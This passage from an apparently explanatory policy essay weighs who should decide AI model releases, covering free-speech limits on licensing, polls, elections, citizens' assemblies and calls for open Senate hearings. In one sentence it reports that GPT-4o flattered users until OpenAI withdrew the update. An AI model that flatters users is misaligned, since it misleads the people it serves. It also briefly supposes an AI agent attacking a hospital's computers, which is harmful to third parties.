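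In the United States, free-speech law may be the hardest obstacle. The Supreme Court ruled in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that a film licensing board had to either approve a film quickly or quickly go to court to block it, and that the board had the burden of proof. In drug approval, by contrast, the company has to prove that its drug is safe and effective. If courts treated releasing a model as speech, they might reject a system that put the burden of proof on the developer.

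Courts have not settled whether that is the right comparison. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. A licence that dealt only with a model's ability to break into computers would probably be easier to defend than one that also examined the political views in its output. This is a legal reason to separate decisions about how a model should behave from decisions about whether to release it.

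### Does the public already have enough say?

Defenders of company discretion can point out that hundreds of millions of people use these models and can stop at any time. When users complained about GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI withdrew the update within days, much faster than any agency would have acted. OpenAI's survey also found that people mostly agreed with rules the company had written by itself, though in the Quinnipiac poll 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But customers represent the public poorly when the harm falls on someone else. A hospital whose computers are attacked by an AI agent may never have bought anything from the company that built the agent.

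The case for elected government is stronger. Voters chose the president who withdrew Fable 5 and the legislators who passed AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. They can remove these officials, but not 40 citizens whom a university picked at random. Voters also seem to be paying attention. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

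Public demand for new institutions is less evident. A British petition for a national citizens' assembly on AI with binding recommendations closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. The low count could mean that few people wanted an assembly or that few had heard of the idea, but it makes it hard to argue that the public is demanding a seat on a review panel.

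Elections give the public only imprecise influence over a release, though, because voters choose between candidates who also differ on taxes, abortion and immigration. The AP-NORC poll found that 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well. Elected officials have also made some of the most important decisions in private. The administration's framework for testing models was still secret in September 2026, so voters could not judge it before the midterms. In 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer held nine closed meetings on AI, and Hickok and Rotenberg complain that these gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators while excluding the press and public.

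The best way to give the public a say is probably for Congress to do its ordinary work in public. A law passed after open hearings and a recorded vote, setting out when an official may block a model, would have a stronger claim to represent Americans than an online survey or a small assembly. It could also require comment periods or public seats where they would help. Hickok and Rotenberg want the new Senate to begin by holding its AI hearings in public when it meets in January 2027.
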